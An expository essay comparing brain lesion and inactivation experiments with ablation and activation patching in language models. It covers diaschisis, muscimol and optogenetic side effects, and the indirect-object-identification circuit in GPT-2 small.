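# Brain Lesions and Network Ablations: Do Exact Interventions Avoid the Known Errors of Inference?

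## What are lesion and ablation experiments supposed to show?

In a lesion experiment, a researcher destroys or silences part of a brain to find out what that part does. In an ablation experiment, a researcher overwrites the numbers that one part of an artificial neural network computes, lets the rest of the computation run, and looks at what happens to the output. Neuroscientists have done lesion experiments since the early nineteenth century. Network ablation is much newer, and is a common method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal parts of a trained network produce a given behaviour, and how.

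In both experiments, researchers remove a part, observe that a behaviour gets worse, and conclude that the part contributes to that behaviour. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* includes the famous example of H.M., a patient studied by Brenda Milner and colleagues. Surgeons had removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, and afterwards he had severe trouble forming new memories. Neuroscientists inferred that an intact hippocampus plays a crucial role in forming them.

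A deficit alone is fairly weak evidence that the damaged area supports a particular function, since a sick or drowsy patient does badly at everything. Researchers therefore look for what *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) calls a dissociation, in which the lesion impairs function A but not function B. A double dissociation, in which damage to another area impairs B but not A, is stronger evidence. It also rules out the explanation that A was just the harder task.

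### Cause, necessity and sufficiency

A brain scanner can show that an area becomes active whenever a person reads, but recordings cannot easily show whether the area contributes to reading or only receives a copy of a signal that another area computes and uses. Silencing the area can, at least in principle, because reading should not change if the area plays no part in it. According to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesions still carry authority because manipulation should separate the causes of a behaviour from things that merely vary with it. Critics of brain imaging say it has a "causality gap", which *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* offers as a reason to go back to lesions.

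*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models, using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests. On the bottom rung, association, a researcher finds only that certain internal values predict refusal. On the middle rung, intervention, the researcher sets those values and refusals become more or less frequent. This supports the causal claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not establish that this place is *the* refusal mechanism. The top rung is for counterfactuals about a single case, such as which internal change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt.

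Damage from strokes and injuries is hard to place on the ladder, because no experimenter assigned the lesion. Bell and Bultitude list the resulting problems. Stroke damage follows the blood vessels rather than the borders between functional areas. Patients are often old and have other illnesses. Researchers may first meet them weeks or years after the damage, when the brain has had time to reorganise. Animal experiments remove most of these problems, since the experimenter chooses where and when to make the lesion and how soon to start testing.

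*Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* gives the common summary of the logic, that inhibiting a circuit shows whether it is necessary for a behaviour and activating it shows whether it is sufficient. The two terms are easy to reverse. If a lesion of part P always abolishes behaviour B, the lesion is sufficient for the deficit, and so P is necessary for B. It doesn't follow that P is enough for B by itself, or that damage elsewhere would leave B intact.

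Even "necessary" may be too strong. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* reproduces a passage in which the neuroscientist Grobstein concluded that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour but can never prove it necessary. If the animal still performs the behaviour, the remaining tissue must be adequate. If it fails, the damage may have disturbed a distant circuit that could otherwise have produced the behaviour. Grobstein's conclusion seems too sweeping, because a claim of necessity seems reasonable when the deficit is the same in every individual and does not fade with time. But the claim still assumes a lot. If a symptom lasts only until the surviving tissue adapts, the lost area may never have been necessary. "P contributes to B" is the safer conclusion, and most of the problems arise when researchers try to conclude more than that.

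### Three ways to silence brain tissue

A lesion is permanent. The oldest method is aspiration, in which a surgeon opens the skull and removes tissue by suction and cautery; Bell and Bultitude trace it to Jean Pierre Flourens in the 1820s. The surgeon can see the tissue being removed, and no other common technique gives near-complete, confirmed removal of a large area of cortex. But suction also removes fibres of passage, the axons that only run through the area on their way elsewhere. An excitotoxic lesion can spare these fibres. The experimenter injects a poison such as ibotenic acid, which overstimulates the neurons until they die. This method reaches deep structures that a surgeon cannot see, but it is hard to tell how far the poison spread. With either method, the animal needs days to weeks of recovery before testing.

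Inactivation is temporary, and the classic drug for it is muscimol. It mimics GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and so stops every cell with GABA receptors from firing. Because signals still arrive along axons from other areas, muscimol can be used to separate incoming activity from local activity, as in an experiment described in *Asymmetric Multisensory Interactions of Visual and Somatosensory Responses*. According to Bell and Bultitude, the drug takes effect in 10 to 20 minutes and lasts a few hours, with traces up to a day later. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, the experimenters infused about 2 microlitres over some 40 minutes, through a probe that also recorded from the tissue. Detectable spiking stopped on every recording contact and stayed absent for the rest of the session, typically 2.5 to 3.5 hours. The drug usually spreads less than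 2 millimetres. The area recovered within about two days, and the team infused the drug at most once a week.

Optogenetic silencing inactivates neurons with light, using an added gene that makes cells light-sensitive. Direct inhibition puts light-driven pumps or channels into excitatory neurons, so that light shuts them down. The indirect method makes *inhibitory* neurons excitable by light, and these then silence their neighbours. In *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared eight variants in awake mice. Driving inhibitory neurons in genetically modified mice cut the firing of nearby excitatory cells by more than 80% at low laser power (0.5 to 1.5 milliwatts). Two common light-driven pumps needed roughly ten times the power for a similar effect. A newer light-gated channel for direct inhibition did better than either,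 at 0.1 milliwatts. The silenced patch was about a millimetre across, wider than the spread of the light.

Light is attractive mainly for its timing, because an experimenter can silence an area for a fraction of a second within one trial and leave the next trial alone. But *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) identifies a trade-off in every method of inactivation, including light. An experimenter who tries to cover the whole target risks silencing its neighbours too, which inflates the deficit. Silencing a smaller area may spare enough of the target to keep the behaviour going, making the area look less important than it is.

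### A transformer and a test sentence

The networks studied are mostly transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that suits ablation well. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream, and later layers read the results of earlier ones from it.

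Each layer makes two additions. If $x$ is the residual stream on entry, then

$$x' = x + \sum_j h_j(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x').$$

The $h_j$ are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head computes a weight for each earlier token, combines information from those tokens according to the weights, and adds the result at the current position. The term $m$ is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, a block of ordinary artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can replace one term in the sum with something else.

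Layer normalisation complicates this sum. It rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each layer reads it, and once more at the end of the network. The influence of any one head therefore depends partly on the size of everything else in the sum. Elhage and colleagues mostly leave layer normalisation out of their analysis for simplicity, but it still affects the results of an ablation in a real model.

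After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A token whose logit is $d$ higher than another's is $e^d$ times as probable.

The standard test case in this research is a small task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", a competent reader continues with "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off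 the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower score of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it requires the right name to be the model's top choice among all tokens, not just the likelier of the two names.

Wang and colleagues took one head at a time and replaced its direct contribution to the logits with the contribution it made on a sentence with three unrelated names. For most heads, this made little difference. Replacing the contribution of any of three heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head, caused a large drop in the logit difference. Doing the same to two others, 10.7 and 11.10, caused a large rise, so the model did better at the task without their direct contribution. The first three heads put much of their attention on the right name and copied whatever name they attended to, so the team called them name movers. Working backwards from these heads, they found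 a circuit, meaning a subset of components responsible for a behaviour, with 26 heads. Roughly, early heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice, middle heads steer attention away from "Mary", and the name movers copy the remaining name.

The ablation-like step only identified the heads. The claim that they move names came from examining their attention and weights.

### Overwriting an activation

Ablation and related methods differ only in what value the researcher substitutes for the original. Li and Janson (2024) give a compact notation for this in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Let $A$ be a component, say head 9.9, and $A(x)$ its activation, the value it computes on input $x$. Then $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on input $x$ when the researcher sets the value of $A$ to $a$ and everything downstream runs as usual. Some methods also need two inputs, a clean one on which the model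 shows the behaviour and a similar counterfactual one that differs in some relevant fact.

| Method | Replacement value | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | $M_A(x,\ 0)$ |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over many inputs $X'$ | $M_A(x,\ \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ |
| Resample ablation | Its activation on a random other input $X'$ | $M_A(x,\ A(X'))$ |
| Activation patching | Its activation on a chosen input $x^*$ | $M_A(x,\ A(x^*))$ |
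| Noising | Counterfactual activation, in a clean run | $M_A(x_{\text{clean}},\ A(x_{\text{cf}}))$ |
| Denoising | Clean activation, in a counterfactual run | $M_A(x_{\text{cf}},\ A(x_{\text{clean}}))$ |

Activation patching has two directions, noising and denoising. The effect of any of these operations is how much the replacement changes the logit difference.

Usage is not settled. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), and for Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, "resample ablation" covers replacement with an activation from a counterfactual input, which makes it much the same thing as noising. Li and Janson draw the other input at random. Their narrower sense is worth keeping, because it marks a real difference. Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that carries no information about the current sentence. A matched counterfactual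 shares nearly everything with the current sentence, so patching takes away only the part that differs. (A replacement can also do damage by feeding false information to later layers, which makes the choice among these methods matter a good deal.)

Suppose a researcher uses noising to find which heads help the model tell giver from receiver. They first run the model on the counterfactual sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, *John* gave the apple to", where the answer is "Mary", and save every head's activation. Then they run it on the original sentence, replace head 9.9's activation with the saved one, and measure the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". If the difference falls, the head was carrying information about who gave and who received. They repeat this for the other 143 heads. The replacement preserves whatever the two sentences have in common, such as the language,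 the store and the expectation that a name comes next.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this precision also limits patching, which finds only those components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Swapping the giver will not reveal the parts of the model that predict *some* name at this point, however essential they are. If the giver is changed to "Alice" instead, no name occurs twice, so the experiment also picks up components that detect repetition. The scale can also mislead when the counterfactual swaps the two names' roles, because the logit difference is then positive in the original run and roughly equally negative in the counterfactual run. A patch that brings the counterfactual run's difference up to zero has "restored" half the behaviour on that scale, but so would setting all the logits to the same number.

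The result of a patching experiment can depend on the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose a component C responds only if A *and* B both carry the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising only one of them does nothing because the other still has the wrong value, so denoising misses both. Now suppose C responds if A *or* B carries the signal. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still carries the signal. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss components that matter, and which ones are missed depends on the wiring that the experiment was supposed to reveal. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*,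 Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that noising and denoising estimate different causal quantities. They also describe noising as the default way to measure a component's importance in transformers, and patching in general as the field's standard instrument.

"Sufficient" also has a weak meaning here. A late component's activation in the clean run already reflects the computation of every earlier layer, so copying it into the other run also copies the results of that computation. In the extreme case, a researcher could copy the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer. This would always restore the answer, but it would not show how the model reached it.

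Noising and the ablations are the counterparts of lesions and inactivation. Denoising has no close counterpart in neuroscience. The nearest is optogenetic activation, which makes cells fire but does not restore the exact activity they had on another occasion.

### The case that networks are easier

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, argues in the short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that people who study artificial networks have a far easier job than neuroscientists and should exploit that as fully as they can. Olah disclaims any real knowledge of neuroscience. The essay lists six advantages, several of which bear directly on ablation.

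One advantage of studying networks is that a researcher can record every neuron on millions of inputs, without noise or fatigue, and find the same neurons unchanged later. After ablating head 9.9, they can measure exactly what changed in every later head and neuron. In optogenetics, by contrast, experimenters rarely measure either the direct or the indirect effects of a manipulation on neural activity, as Li and colleagues point out. Researchers can also inspect a network's wiring, including the strength of each connection, which is stored as a number in a file. Neuroscientists are still working to map which neurons connect to which, and even a finished map would not give them the strength of each connection.

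Researchers also have more control over the intervention in an artificial network. Muscimol spreads through a millimetre or two of tissue, and light silences most cells but not all, whereas a researcher can set one artificial neuron to exactly zero without intervening on any other. Olah mentions two early results of this kind. Bau and colleagues ablated particular neurons in an image generator, which removed trees and windows from its pictures. Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing agent blind to one type of enemy while its other abilities survived, a pattern neuropsychologists call a dissociation.

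Researchers can also all study the same network. No two animals have the same neurons, and an animal eventually dies, but anyone can load InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and find that neuron 447 in layer 4c detects cars. Researchers were still testing new methods on the IOI heads of GPT-2 small in 2026, and when they disagree with Wang and colleagues, differences between individual brains cannot be the reason.

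The remaining items matter less for ablation. Many image networks reuse the same weights across the picture, so early vision in InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. Researchers can also construct an input from scratch to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, which helps to show what it detects, and they can run their experiments without making animals suffer.

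The biggest advantage of ablation may be one that the essay implies but does not list: a researcher can run the same sentence through the same network twice, once with the ablation and once without. No experimenter can do that with an animal, which by the second trial is a little more tired, a little more practised, or has had surgery, so they have to average over many trials and compare groups. The network has no surgery to recover from, and its weights stay frozen between the two runs, so it cannot relearn the task. Any difference in the output is therefore due only to the overwritten value. This is about as good as causal evidence gets for that one sentence, though Joshi and colleagues would add that any conclusion about other sentences requires further assumptions.

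So the effect of the intervention is known exactly, but researchers want to conclude what the component does when nobody intervenes. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), drawing that conclusion from activation patching typically requires three assumptions: that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive, and that the score measures the property of interest. A more precise overwrite does not make any of these more likely to be true. Activations can also change even though the weights are frozen, because later heads compute their outputs from whatever the ablation has left in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over copying the name when the name movers are ablated. Neuroscientists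 have spent a long time learning how a real deficit can lead to a wrong conclusion. How many of their mistakes came from imprecise lesions, and how many would remain if the lesions were exact?

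## Why can silencing one brain area impair a function carried out in another?

Even a perfectly precise lesion affects other areas, because the neurons it destroys were sending signals to them. If one of those areas works badly without its usual input, the animal or patient loses that area's function, and a researcher may attribute the loss to the lesioned area. *Diaschisis* (Carrera and Tononi, 2014) traces the dispute over these distant effects to the 1870s, when Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard suggested to the French Society of Biology that they cause part of a patient's deficit. His colleagues, who wanted to assign each function to a place, were indifferent at best.

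### Diaschisis

Constantin von Monakow named this phenomenon diaschisis in 1914, from Greek words for splitting across. He defined it as a loss of excitability in an intact brain area, caused when a focal lesion elsewhere breaks the connection between the two. The loss fades with time, so the same lesion can produce many deficits in the first week and far fewer a month later.

For the next fifty years doctors had no good way to measure diaschisis, and they used it to explain almost every symptom that the lesion did not. Some of those symptoms probably came from swelling, or from tissue around a stroke that was short of blood but still alive. From the late 1970s, scanners that measure blood flow and energy use let researchers look at the distant areas directly.

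The mechanism is mostly a loss of excitation. According to Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2022), in *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, long-range connections in the human cortex are almost exclusively excitatory. A stroke therefore deprives distant areas of excitation, and their neurons respond less to the inputs they still have. The best-known case is crossed cerebellar diaschisis. Each half of the cortex excites the opposite half of the cerebellum through a relay in the brainstem, so after a stroke in the left cortex, the right half of the cerebellum uses less energy and receives less blood, although the stroke never touched it. (Activity can also go up. Excitatory fibres may end on inhibitory neurons, and an area that loses them loses some of its restraint. Carrera and Tononi count this as diaschisis too, though von Monakow did not.)

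Carrera and Tononi distinguish several types, according to what changes in the intact tissue:

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | Energy use falls even when the person is doing nothing | The cerebellar hemisphere opposite a cortical stroke |
| Functional | The response to a task or stimulus is abnormal | After damage to the left putamen, the right cerebellum responded weakly during a right-hand task but looked normal at rest |
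| Dynamic (a subtype of functional) | The response is abnormal in some tasks only | After damage to Broca's area, a temporal area responded weakly during reading, but in one patient a task about word meaning still activated it |
| Connectional | Activity in two distant areas becomes more or less closely coupled | Left and right parietal areas after a right-hemisphere stroke |
| Connectomal | The organisation of connections across the whole brain changes | Mostly computer simulations of lesions, as of 2014 |

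Dynamic diaschisis makes it especially hard to localise a function, because the distant area still works and fails only when it depends on the missing input. A man known as SM may be an example. Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage*, describe his trouble recognising objects as so severe that damage to both hemispheres seemed likely at first. He named 61% of intact pictures, against 97% for healthy people. But scans showed a single lesion on the right side, of 990 cubic millimetres, about the size of a sugar cube. The matching area on the left looked structurally intact, and it responded normally when SM only viewed objects but abnormally when he had to tell them apart. A researcher who knew only the lesion and the behaviour would have attributed to the right side a function that both sides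 normally share. However, this is one case, and SM was injured in a car accident almost thirty years earlier, so slow reorganisation or damage too fine for a scan could also explain the left side's abnormal responses.

Jia, Sheng and Naeije (2025), in *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*, pooled 66 studies of 3,021 stroke patients and estimated that 53% had diaschisis, with a confidence interval of 47 to 58%. The estimate for the crossed cerebellar type, which most of the studies looked for, was 49%. Estimates depended heavily on the imaging method. One MRI method for measuring blood flow gave 67%, and another gave 28%. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and Jia and colleagues advise reading the 53% as an average over methods and patients. Evidence outside stroke is thin. Evans, Tosun and colleagues (2025), in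 *Mapping the Landscape of Diaschisis in Traumatic Brain Injury*, found only 23 studies, more than half of them in animals.

Jia and colleagues counted any drop in blood flow, metabolism or activity in an intact, connected area, whether or not the patient had a matching symptom. Roughly half of stroke patients show such a remote effect on a scan, but the share with a deficit because of it could be much smaller. The best clinical evidence for such deficits comes from strokes deep in the brain. Carrera and Tononi describe a patient with severe amnesia after a stroke in the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex, whose posterior cingulate cortex was using less glucose than normal. Other patients with thalamic strokes became apathetic in a way almost identical to patients with damage to the medial frontal lobe. But Carrera and Tononi found no definite effect of crossed cerebellar diaschisis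 on behaviour in humans, monkeys or rodents.

Later reviewers are more confident. Sheng, Jia and Naeije (2026), in *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, cite work linking persistent cerebellar diaschisis to poorer recovery, and Evans and colleagues cite a comparison in which patients with it did worse than controls with similar strokes. That comparison matched patients for age, stroke type, side and location but not for lesion size, and a bigger stroke could plausibly cause both the diaschisis and the poor recovery.

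### A skill that survives the lesion but not the drug

Animal experiments can separate the loss of an area's own function from the effects of silencing it on other areas. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) temporarily disrupted brain areas that earlier lesion studies had shown to be unnecessary for a learned skill. If the skill fails during the disruption, the likely reason is that another area, which the skill does need, has stopped working properly.

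The experiments began with rats that earned water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat settled on its own sequence of paw movements and repeated it very precisely. The same laboratory had already removed motor cortex from trained rats and found the sequences intact when it tested them 5 to 10 days later.

Otchy and colleagues then injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side controlling the preferred paw. The share of well-timed presses dropped sharply and the paw movements became disordered. Injections of salt solution had no effect. The temporary muscimol injections did more harm than the permanent lesions, even though they affected less tissue. In other laboratories, injections ten times as large spread through 4 to 14 cubic millimetres, whereas the lesions exceeded 23. In one rat, a weak dose of muscimol disrupted the skill. The team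 later removed that rat's motor cortex, and ten days after the operation it pressed the lever as well as ever. This is perhaps the experiment's most persuasive result, because differences between animals cannot explain it.

In five other rats, the team used light to excite motor cortex instead of silencing it, starting at the first lever press. The light caused no visible movement in resting rats, but one second of it disrupted the sequence. A 50-millisecond pulse also disrupted the sequence in the three rats that received it. Apparently, a sudden increase or decrease in motor cortex's output can be enough to disrupt the circuits below it.

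Nobody knew which circuits those were, so the team turned to zebra finches, whose song system is much better mapped. A small cluster of neurons called Nif sends excitatory fibres to another cluster, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. The team destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. Surgery stops a finch singing for a day or two. These five started again on the second day, and their songs matched the ones they had sung before surgery.

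Muscimol in Nif had a very different effect. All five birds in this group typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young finches that have not yet learned a song. Their syllable lengths did not differ significantly from those of birds whose HVC had been destroyed, though with five birds in each group this is a fairly weak test. Inactivating Nif seemed to have disabled HVC.

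Alternatively, the drug could have leaked into HVC. To check, the team injected the same dose closer to HVC, 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, in five birds. Their songs did not change. Injecting a third of the dose into Nif disrupted two birds' songs about as badly as the full dose. If leakage had caused the disruption, the injections closer to HVC should have changed the birds' songs, and the smaller dose should have had a weaker effect.

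The team then implanted electrodes in 11 birds and destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current, recording from HVC throughout. In the four birds where the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif, spontaneous activity in HVC fell at once and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours (give or take 1.5). If the recovery was exponential, HVC regained about 63% of the lost activity in that time. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were unrecognisable. The songs were back to normal by the second day. By the third, HVC's activity during song differed from the original pattern by no more than the usual drift in such recordings.

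Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the current destroyed, the less HVC's activity resembled its old pattern (a correlation of −0.91). That fits a loss of input from Nif much better than a general shock to HVC from the current itself.

### Recovery without practice

Otchy and colleagues chose two skills that would let them rule out the usual explanation for recovery from a lesion, which is that the animal relearns the task with its remaining tissue. A rat recovering from surgery retrains its basic movements by walking and handling food, but it cannot practise a lever sequence without a lever. In their first session back, the lesioned rats performed their old sequences with all their individual quirks. The first songs of the finches with lesions on both sides also matched their old songs, quirks included. Animals that had relearned the task would have needed practice, and would have been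 unlikely to arrive at the same quirks.

The finches with one-sided lesions did sing while recovering, so practice might have helped them. But the timing pattern in their HVC recovered mostly overnight, between the last song of one day and the first of the next.

The explanation that the team favours is homeostasis: neurons adjust their own excitability to keep their activity near its usual level. To see whether this would be enough, they simulated HVC as a chain of 1,200 neurons in 80 groups, where each group excites the next like a row of dominoes. The voltage $V$ of each neuron follows

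$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = g_L\,(V_L - V) + I_{\text{syn}} + I_{\text{Nif}} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $C$ is the neuron's capacitance, and the first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting value $V_L$ of −60 millivolts, with a strength set by the leak conductance $g_L$. $I_{\text{syn}}$ is the input from the previous group and $I_{\text{Nif}}$ is the input from Nif. The neuron fires a burst when $V$ reaches −50 millivolts. When $I_{\text{Nif}}$ was removed, many neurons never reached that voltage, and the chain ran slowly or stopped partway.

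The team then added a simple rule. After each simulated song, a neuron that had stayed silent lowered its firing threshold by one microvolt, and a neuron that had fired too much raised it by the same amount. After a few thousand songs, the chain ran to the end again. The required adjustment is small because, in the model, the average input from Nif divided by the leak conductance is about 1 millivolt, a tenth of the gap between rest and threshold. A neuron that stayed silent every time would therefore make up for the lost input in about a thousand songs.

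The model also correctly predicted that songs would be slow and would often break off early just after the lesion. This is decent support for homeostasis in general, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. The simulation worked about equally well when neurons adjusted their leak conductance or the strength of their synapses instead, and Otchy and colleagues accept that something else entirely may be responsible. The recovery was also not quite complete, since finches with lesions on both sides were still singing measurably more slowly at the end of the week of testing than before the lesions.

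### Instructive and permissive roles

Why should a change in excitability restore a skill in its exact old form? Consider a simplified downstream neuron that ought to fire at particular moments. It receives a signal $s(t)$ that marks those moments and a constant background drive $b$ from area P, and it fires when

$$s(t) + b > \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is its threshold. If an experimenter silences P, the left side falls by $b$ and the neuron misses its moments. If the threshold then drops by $b$ as well, the condition becomes $s(t) > \theta - b$, which is the original condition rearranged. The neuron fires at the same moments as before, and it has learned nothing. But suppose P had been supplying $s(t)$. A lower threshold could make the neuron fire more often, but it could not tell the neuron *when* to fire.

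Otchy and colleagues call P permissive in the first case and instructive in the second, borrowing a distinction from genetics and molecular biology. An instructive area supplies information that the task uses. A permissive area supplies no such information, but other areas can't work without its activity.

Silencing an instructive area or a permissive one causes an immediate deficit, so we can't tell them apart by that deficit alone. A full recovery without practice suggests a permissive role. A lasting deficit is harder to interpret, because the area may have been instructive, or it may have supplied more background drive than the surviving neurons could replace. An area's role also depends on the task. Rats need motor cortex to *learn* the lever sequence, and Nif provides HVC with auditory input that young finches need to learn a song by imitation. Both areas probably have instructive roles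 in learning and permissive ones in performance.

These results undercut the common argument that temporary inactivation, by giving the brain no time to compensate, reveals what an area really does. The rest of the brain also has no time to adjust to the missing input, so an inactivation study can overstate an area's role, whereas a lesion study can understate it if other circuits take over. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) reviewed the assumptions behind such experiments in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* and concluded that the results can be hard to interpret when a function is spread across a large network.

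A wiring diagram does not show which connections carry this risk. Li and colleagues mention that in mice, inactivating a frontal motor area on one side has little effect on the matching area in the other hemisphere, despite the many fibres joining them, but inactivating the thalamus makes cortical activity collapse almost immediately. The safest course is to record from the downstream areas, as Otchy and colleagues did in HVC.

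More precise tools would not have helped here. The control injections show that muscimol was acting on Nif, and a perfect inactivation of Nif would presumably have ruined the song just the same. This problem may be worse in artificial networks. A network with frozen weights cannot rebalance itself over two days, so an ablation can give the equivalent of the muscimol result but not of the later test that showed Nif's role was permissive.

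### What the light does besides silencing

Precision would help with a different group of errors, those caused by the method's physical side effects. Neuroscientists have measured these side effects most thoroughly for optogenetic silencing, which is meant to be more precise than other methods.

Li and colleagues found that silencing spreads further than the light that causes it. In the mouse cortex, blue light falls to half its strength 135 micrometres to the side of the beam's centre. But when they used enough light to remove 90% of the firing at the centre, most methods were still half as effective more than a millimetre away, in a brain about 10 millimetres long. The cause is much the same as in diaschisis, but over a shorter distance, because silenced neurons stop exciting their neighbours, which then excite their own neighbours less. Consistent with this, excitatory and inhibitory neurons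 in the surrounding tissue slowed down together, and silencing began about 10 milliseconds later at 2 millimetres away than at the centre. Injecting the light-sensitivity gene into only a small patch of cortex reduced the radius at which silencing was half as effective to about 0.5 millimetres, since stray light had nothing to act on elsewhere. With GtACR1, the chloride channel that needed the least light, the radius was 0.8 millimetres without that step.

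Silencing one patch of cortex doesn't always quiet the neurons around it. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* (2021), Andrei, Debes and colleagues used light to silence a small patch of visual cortex in two monkeys and recorded from neurons about 300 micrometres away. Of the 214 recordings that the light affected, 42.5% showed suppression at every level of visual contrast, while the other 57.5% showed more firing at some or all contrasts. Stray light is an unlikely explanation, because these neurons changed their firing only when there was something on the screen, and the suppressed ones reacted after about 93 milliseconds, compared with 31 at the lit site. The monkeys' performance suffered consistently only when activity fell at both sites, and the effects on behaviour were mixed when the neighbouring responses were mixed. Experimenters who don't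 record outside the target could easily conclude that the silenced area has an unreliable role in the task. Andrei and colleagues recommend accounting for the full range of changes in the surrounding network.

Light can even reduce the firing of the neurons it is meant to excite. Li and colleagues made a class of inhibitory neurons light-sensitive and lit a wide area of cortex. Over a range of moderate intensities, these neurons fired less. They depend on excitation from the cells they were suppressing, and they lost more of that excitation than the light supplied. Theorists had predicted this paradoxical effect for networks in which strong inhibition restrains strong mutual excitation.

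When the silencing light goes off, neurons briefly fire above their normal rate. Li and colleagues measured a rebound of about 10% after half a second of silencing. After four seconds of silencing, the rebound exceeded 30%, even at low power, and took hundreds of milliseconds to fade. An experimenter who silences an area during one part of a trial may therefore overexcite it during the next. Shorter and weaker pulses reduce this rebound.

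Light also warms tissue, with or without an added gene. *Thermal constraints on in vivo optogenetic manipulations* (2019) reports that common lighting protocols raised the temperature by 0.2 to 2 °C and suppressed firing in several brain regions. In the striatum, a deep structure involved in movement, the light activated a potassium current and biased the direction in which animals turned, even though they had no light-sensitive protein. Heat can also increase firing. In *Optogenetic Modulation and Multi-Electrode Analysis of Cerebellar Networks In Vivo*, five seconds of light raised the firing of 20 cerebellar neurons from 47.5 to 54.4 spikes per second in mice that also lacked the protein. The change built up and faded over roughly two seconds, about as expected from tissue warming and cooling.

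Brief flashes seem much safer. *Localized Temperature Monitoring in Mouse Brain during Light Delivery* reports no measurable warming with 5-millisecond pulses but a clear rise in temperature with 10 seconds of continuous light. Choosing the dose carefully therefore helps, as does a control group that receives the light but not the gene. This group also controls for effects unrelated to heat, because some cells have natural light-sensitive pathways, as *Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments* points out.

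Silencing can have unexpected side effects at axon terminals, where a neuron releases its transmitter. A single neuron often sends branches to several areas, so to test one route, experimenters light only the terminals in one area. They usually used a light-driven proton pump of the archaerhodopsin family, which silences a cell body by making its voltage more negative. *Archaerhodopsin Selectively and Reversibly Silences Synaptic Transmission through Altered pH* reports that at terminals, the pump instead changes the acidity, which blocks the release that a nerve impulse would normally trigger. But *Off-Target Influences of Arch-Mediated Axon Terminal Inhibition on Network Activity and Behavior* found that in brain slices, the same light that weakened these triggered responses made spontaneous ones more frequent, so the pathway was still releasing transmitter without impulses to trigger it.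 Slices without the pump showed neither change.

Chloride channels are no better at silencing axon terminals. Axons contain so much chloride that opening a channel lets it flow out, which excites the axon and can send impulses backwards to the cell body. Li and colleagues saw brief bursts of this excitation with GtACR1 at 0.8 milliwatts of blue light, even though they used a version designed to stay in the cell body. They saw little of it below 0.2 milliwatts. *A bistable inhibitory optoGPCR for multiplexed optogenetic control of neural circuits* proposes a different tool for terminals, a light-activated version of the receptors through which neurons normally reduce their own transmitter release.

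## Why can behaviour recover when the silenced area normally does the work?

Lesions can also mislead in the opposite direction, because an animal may perform a task normally after losing an area that usually contributes to it. *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones* (O'Sullivan, Weible and Wehr, 2019) reports that some 75 years of lesion studies had produced a consensus, despite a few conflicting results, that animals do not need auditory cortex to tell one pure tone from another. But when O'Sullivan and colleagues silenced auditory cortex in nine mice for half a second, only while a tone was playing, the mice chose correctly on 75% of trials instead of 90%.

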